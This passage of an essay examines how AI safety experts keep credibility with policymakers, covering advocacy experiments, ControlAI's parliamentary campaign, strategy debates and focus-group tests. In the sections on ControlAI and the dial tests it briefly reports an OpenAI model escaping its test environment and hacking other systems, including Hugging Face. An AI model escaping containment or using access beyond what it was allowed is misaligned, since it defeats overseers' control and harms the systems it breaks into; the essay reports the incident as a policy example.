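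There is little evidence that officials read experts' public forecasting records. The *AI 2027* forecasters publish theirs, but newspaper coverage still focused mostly on the year in the title. Keeping a public record takes little effort, though, and it gives an expert at least something to show a sceptical aide.

### Research norms, consensus and government institutes

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for safety research, including independent verification and a structured account of uncertainty. Its four-level "disclosure ladder" would let researchers withhold details that could help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten published papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its main claim. The pilot had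 only one coder, and with so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

Independent verification is probably the most useful of the eight principles for credibility, because an official can rely on a second laboratory's result without trusting the first. The Mythos episode suggests that this works, since banks and agencies could check the software flaws themselves. But if only one laboratory adopts strict rules, it will publish more slowly than its rivals. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem, which conferences and funders could solve by requiring everyone to follow the same rules.

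Scientists could also state publicly what they agree on. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) points out that the *International AI Safety Report* gathers evidence, but that no established body works out what AI scientists jointly believe about policy. Bommasani proposes giving that job to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. When they can't agree, they use fixed terms for likelihood and report the dissent.

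A statement from NeurIPS would be harder to dismiss as the work of a clique than a letter from a safety group. It might be weaker than safety experts hope, since eminent researchers disagree about the risk of extinction. But agreement on incident reporting or outside testing would still help a legislator. Bommasani concedes that the AI industry supplies many of the conference's attendees, some of its leaders and much of its money. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, which seems optimistic because critics readily point to company ties.

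Consensus also has little effect on people who distrust the institution behind it. In September 2026, António Guterres cited a UN scientific report on AI's dangers, and within the hour Trump denounced a "globalist scheme" from the same stage.

Government institutes avoid the problems with donors and companies, because taxpayers fund them and ministers can question their staff directly. Britain's AI Security Institute has the best record so far. It has outlasted a change of government and disclosed that one of its own tests went wrong. The Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the American equivalent within five months of taking office. An institute can therefore protect experts from suspicion about money but not from the government that employs them, and its staff usually can't campaign for a law.

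### Kotcher's Facebook posts

Experts who do campaign may worry that arguing for a policy will cost them trust. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this on more than 1,200 American adults. Participants read a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview, as a co-author explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) describes the six versions of the post, in which Wilson did one of the following:

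- reported a recent finding
- discussed the risks and effects of climate change
- set out the pros and cons of several policies
- called for action without saying what kind
- supported limits on carbon dioxide from coal plants
- supported building more nuclear plants

Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's credibility, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes the drop as slight. People seem to have objected to the particular policy more than to advocacy itself. Conservatives found him less credible than others did, whether or not he advocated anything. The experiment didn't test partisan statements, and participants rated all six posts as more scientific than political.

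Several of the same researchers ran a larger experiment, reported in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). They had 2,453 Americans read a newspaper article by Wilson on one of four topics. He gave only information, or added an uncontroversial or a controversial proposal. The table shows how each proposal changed his credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with information alone. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

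| Topic | Uncontroversial proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

The only proposal that hurt his credibility would have required every American to get a flu shot each year. Three others increased it, perhaps because readers thought he wanted to serve the public.

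In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) adapted Kotcher's credibility questions for a Dutch experiment. They gave 996 people a text in which a scientist discussed replacing garden tiles with plants. Participants found the scientist more credible, and especially more caring, when he urged readers to do it, but they were no more likely to feel called to act. Few people have strong feelings about garden tiles, so the result is weak evidence about how advocacy affects credibility in a fight over AI law.

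Other studies have had different results. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites a 2020 study in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that behaviour or policy had to change. Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change* reports that Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* and found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or weakens credibility.

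Almost all these participants were ordinary citizens. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, a study of policy trials, provides one of the few results from decision makers. Trials that advocates had organised scored 4.2 for credibility, the same as the average trial, although the researchers had expected less than 3. The 4.2 comes from a sample of only 35.

An AI safety expert can probably support incident reporting or outside testing without losing much credibility. Supporting a ban on superintelligence may be more damaging, like supporting compulsory flu shots.

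### Leicht's case for a changed agenda

In February 2025, JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Days later, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that the experts' old method had stopped working. In 2023, politicians knew that they didn't understand AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it. By 2025, many thought they did understand it, and an aide could learn with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. A reader of the essay compared this to the American debate over a nuclear test ban, in which equally qualified scientists contradicted one another and damaged their shared image as objective experts.

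Leicht wants distance from the "AI safety" label, but thinks a new name is useless without a new agenda. If the "head of AI security" asks for the same limits on open models as the "head of AI safety" did a year earlier, officials will notice. He thinks safety groups would have to give up some policies to win over Republicans, but doesn't say which. He also warns against "poisoned" wins, such as broad state laws or alliances with opponents of data centres, because critics would blame safety experts for every unpopular clause.

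Events have partly supported Leicht. Eight months later, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan did use California's laws against safety groups. But Leicht also doubted that state laws could achieve much, and California, New York and Illinois have since imposed duties on frontier developers that Congress has not. Experts who followed his advice might have had a better reputation among Republicans but helped pass fewer laws.

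### Alfour's case for saying "extinction"

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks policy groups were wrong to be so cautious. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he argues that most politicians have never heard the case for extinction risk, rather than having heard and rejected it. Policy groups worried about seeming respectable, so they told ControlAI that it couldn't talk to lawmakers about superintelligence and recommended discussing current issues instead.

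The head of CeSIA describes the same habit at CeSIA and other groups. About ten groups, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that did not name a single risk. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA declined to sign, but it had once removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional, which its head now considers a mistake.

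Vagueness can also damage trust, though neither side discusses this much. An official who reads a think tank's bland submission and later learns that its staff privately fear extinction will wonder what else they left out. Health officials lost trust similarly when people learned that a shortage had influenced the advice on masks. An expert should probably give the same answer about extinction in public and in private when someone asks. She doesn't have to open every meeting with it, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues against doing so.

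### ControlAI's 125 signatures

ControlAI has tested plain speech on lawmakers. The nonprofit has prominent businesspeople among its backers, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, but it began with no contacts in the British Parliament. It asked lawmakers there to sign a short statement on AI that mentions extinction and calls for binding regulation. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that ControlAI kept the word "extinction" even though the first staff and MPs to see the statement all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing it.

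García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that about 48.5% of parliamentarians who met ControlAI and did not already support it went on to sign.

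These results show that the people who predicted failure were wrong, at least in Britain, but they are weaker evidence of what the signatories believe. The statement says that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whatever the signatory thinks. It then calls for regulation that the government had already promised, and does not mention the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. Members who agree to a meeting about extinction are also likely to be more sympathetic than those who ignore the email.

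lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and ranks it among the fastest. It gained about 94 supporters a year, against about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. But only about half of the 93 at Westminster were elected MPs, or roughly 46 in 16 months, while a campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union signed up 87 MPs in 12. That cause was already popular and had rich, well-connected leaders, so ControlAI's total is still impressive for a team of about three. Both authors belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and they admit the conflict of interest.

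The signatures have led to some parliamentary activity, including two debates in the House of Lords. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Sobel also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, although Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. In July, Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords, was leading ControlAI's push for Britain to treat AI as a national security threat, according to Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026).

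lgonza found about one documented ministerial meeting for ControlAI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with at least 530 for the AI industry and its allies. ControlAI's campaign aims mainly at ordinary members of Parliament, so this isn't a fair measure of its skill, but ministers control most British legislation.

Plain speech may also deserve only part of the credit, because AI incidents can make legislators listen to any expert, blunt or cautious. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI progress made members more interested. Something similar happened in the United States, where ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through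 2026 midterms and beyond*.

### What moved conservatives in August

The research firm Engagious used "dial tests", in which focus groups react moment by moment to a script, to compare appeals to authority with the Hugging Face incident. It ran the tests in late July 2026 and again in August, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The July script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei do. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

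In August, instead of using the three executives, the firm gave participants a simple account of how OpenAI's model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says warnings about future risks no longer seemed like fearmongering. Participants in July had supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, and conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation".

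Engagious did not name the client who paid for the tests or say how many people took part. It was looking for a message that would build support for safety rules, so the client probably wanted it to find one. The August script also differed in other ways, for instance because it included an admission that the risk sounded like Hollywood, so the incident may not explain the whole result. Still, the result fits what happened with Mythos, when officials who distrusted Anthropic acted on a danger that others could check.

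The tests don't fully support either side of the argument about plain speech. Participants accepted frank talk of catastrophe, as Alfour would expect, but only after they had heard about something that had already happened. ControlAI's statement opens by appealing to the authority of scientists and chief executives, which worked on British parliamentarians but might not work on American conservatives.

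### What allies and independence cost

Transformer argues that safety experts need a broad public movement more than better briefings for officials. It cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, whose main complaints about their field were that it was too insular and its arguments too theoretical. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says experts can't match the industry's money unless they ally with people who already worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. Extinction ranked last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll, so it may not reach the agenda on its own.

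A movement is harder to control than a think tank, and opponents will ask safety experts to answer for everyone who shares their fears, which they can't do. The Center for AI Safety hired the broadcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement, then parted with him about two weeks later when clips emerged of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words. In April 2026, police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The suspect had posted in an online forum run by the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

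Allies also limit what experts can accept. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft law that would have applied the strongest state rules for frontier AI nationwide and funded the federal testing centre. In return, it would have overruled many state AI laws. Leicht reports that prominent safety groups rejected it, and that one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan, including one that ended with a vigil for dead children. He thinks the groups deliberately chose to wait for a better deal and to keep a very broad alliance, most of whose members, such as unions and child safety groups, would never give up state laws. He calls neither choice unreasonable but thinks the strategy has serious drawbacks. A legislator who offers real safety rules and is then attacked in an advertisement like that one has less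 reason to consult safety experts again. Leicht liked the draft, however, and its opponents may be right that a better deal will come.

Election spending does partisan damage more directly. Safety donors backed Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in New York, while Leading the Future spent heavily against him. Leicht puts the money behind Bores at $19 million. Bores lost, and Leicht says congressional leaders have since encouraged members to avoid taking any position on AI.

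Experts could instead try to look independent by keeping away from AI companies, but then they would know less. METR could measure AI's effect on Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave METR's investigators access. That access also had a drawback, because METR left some evidence out of its public report and outsiders have to take that evidence on trust.
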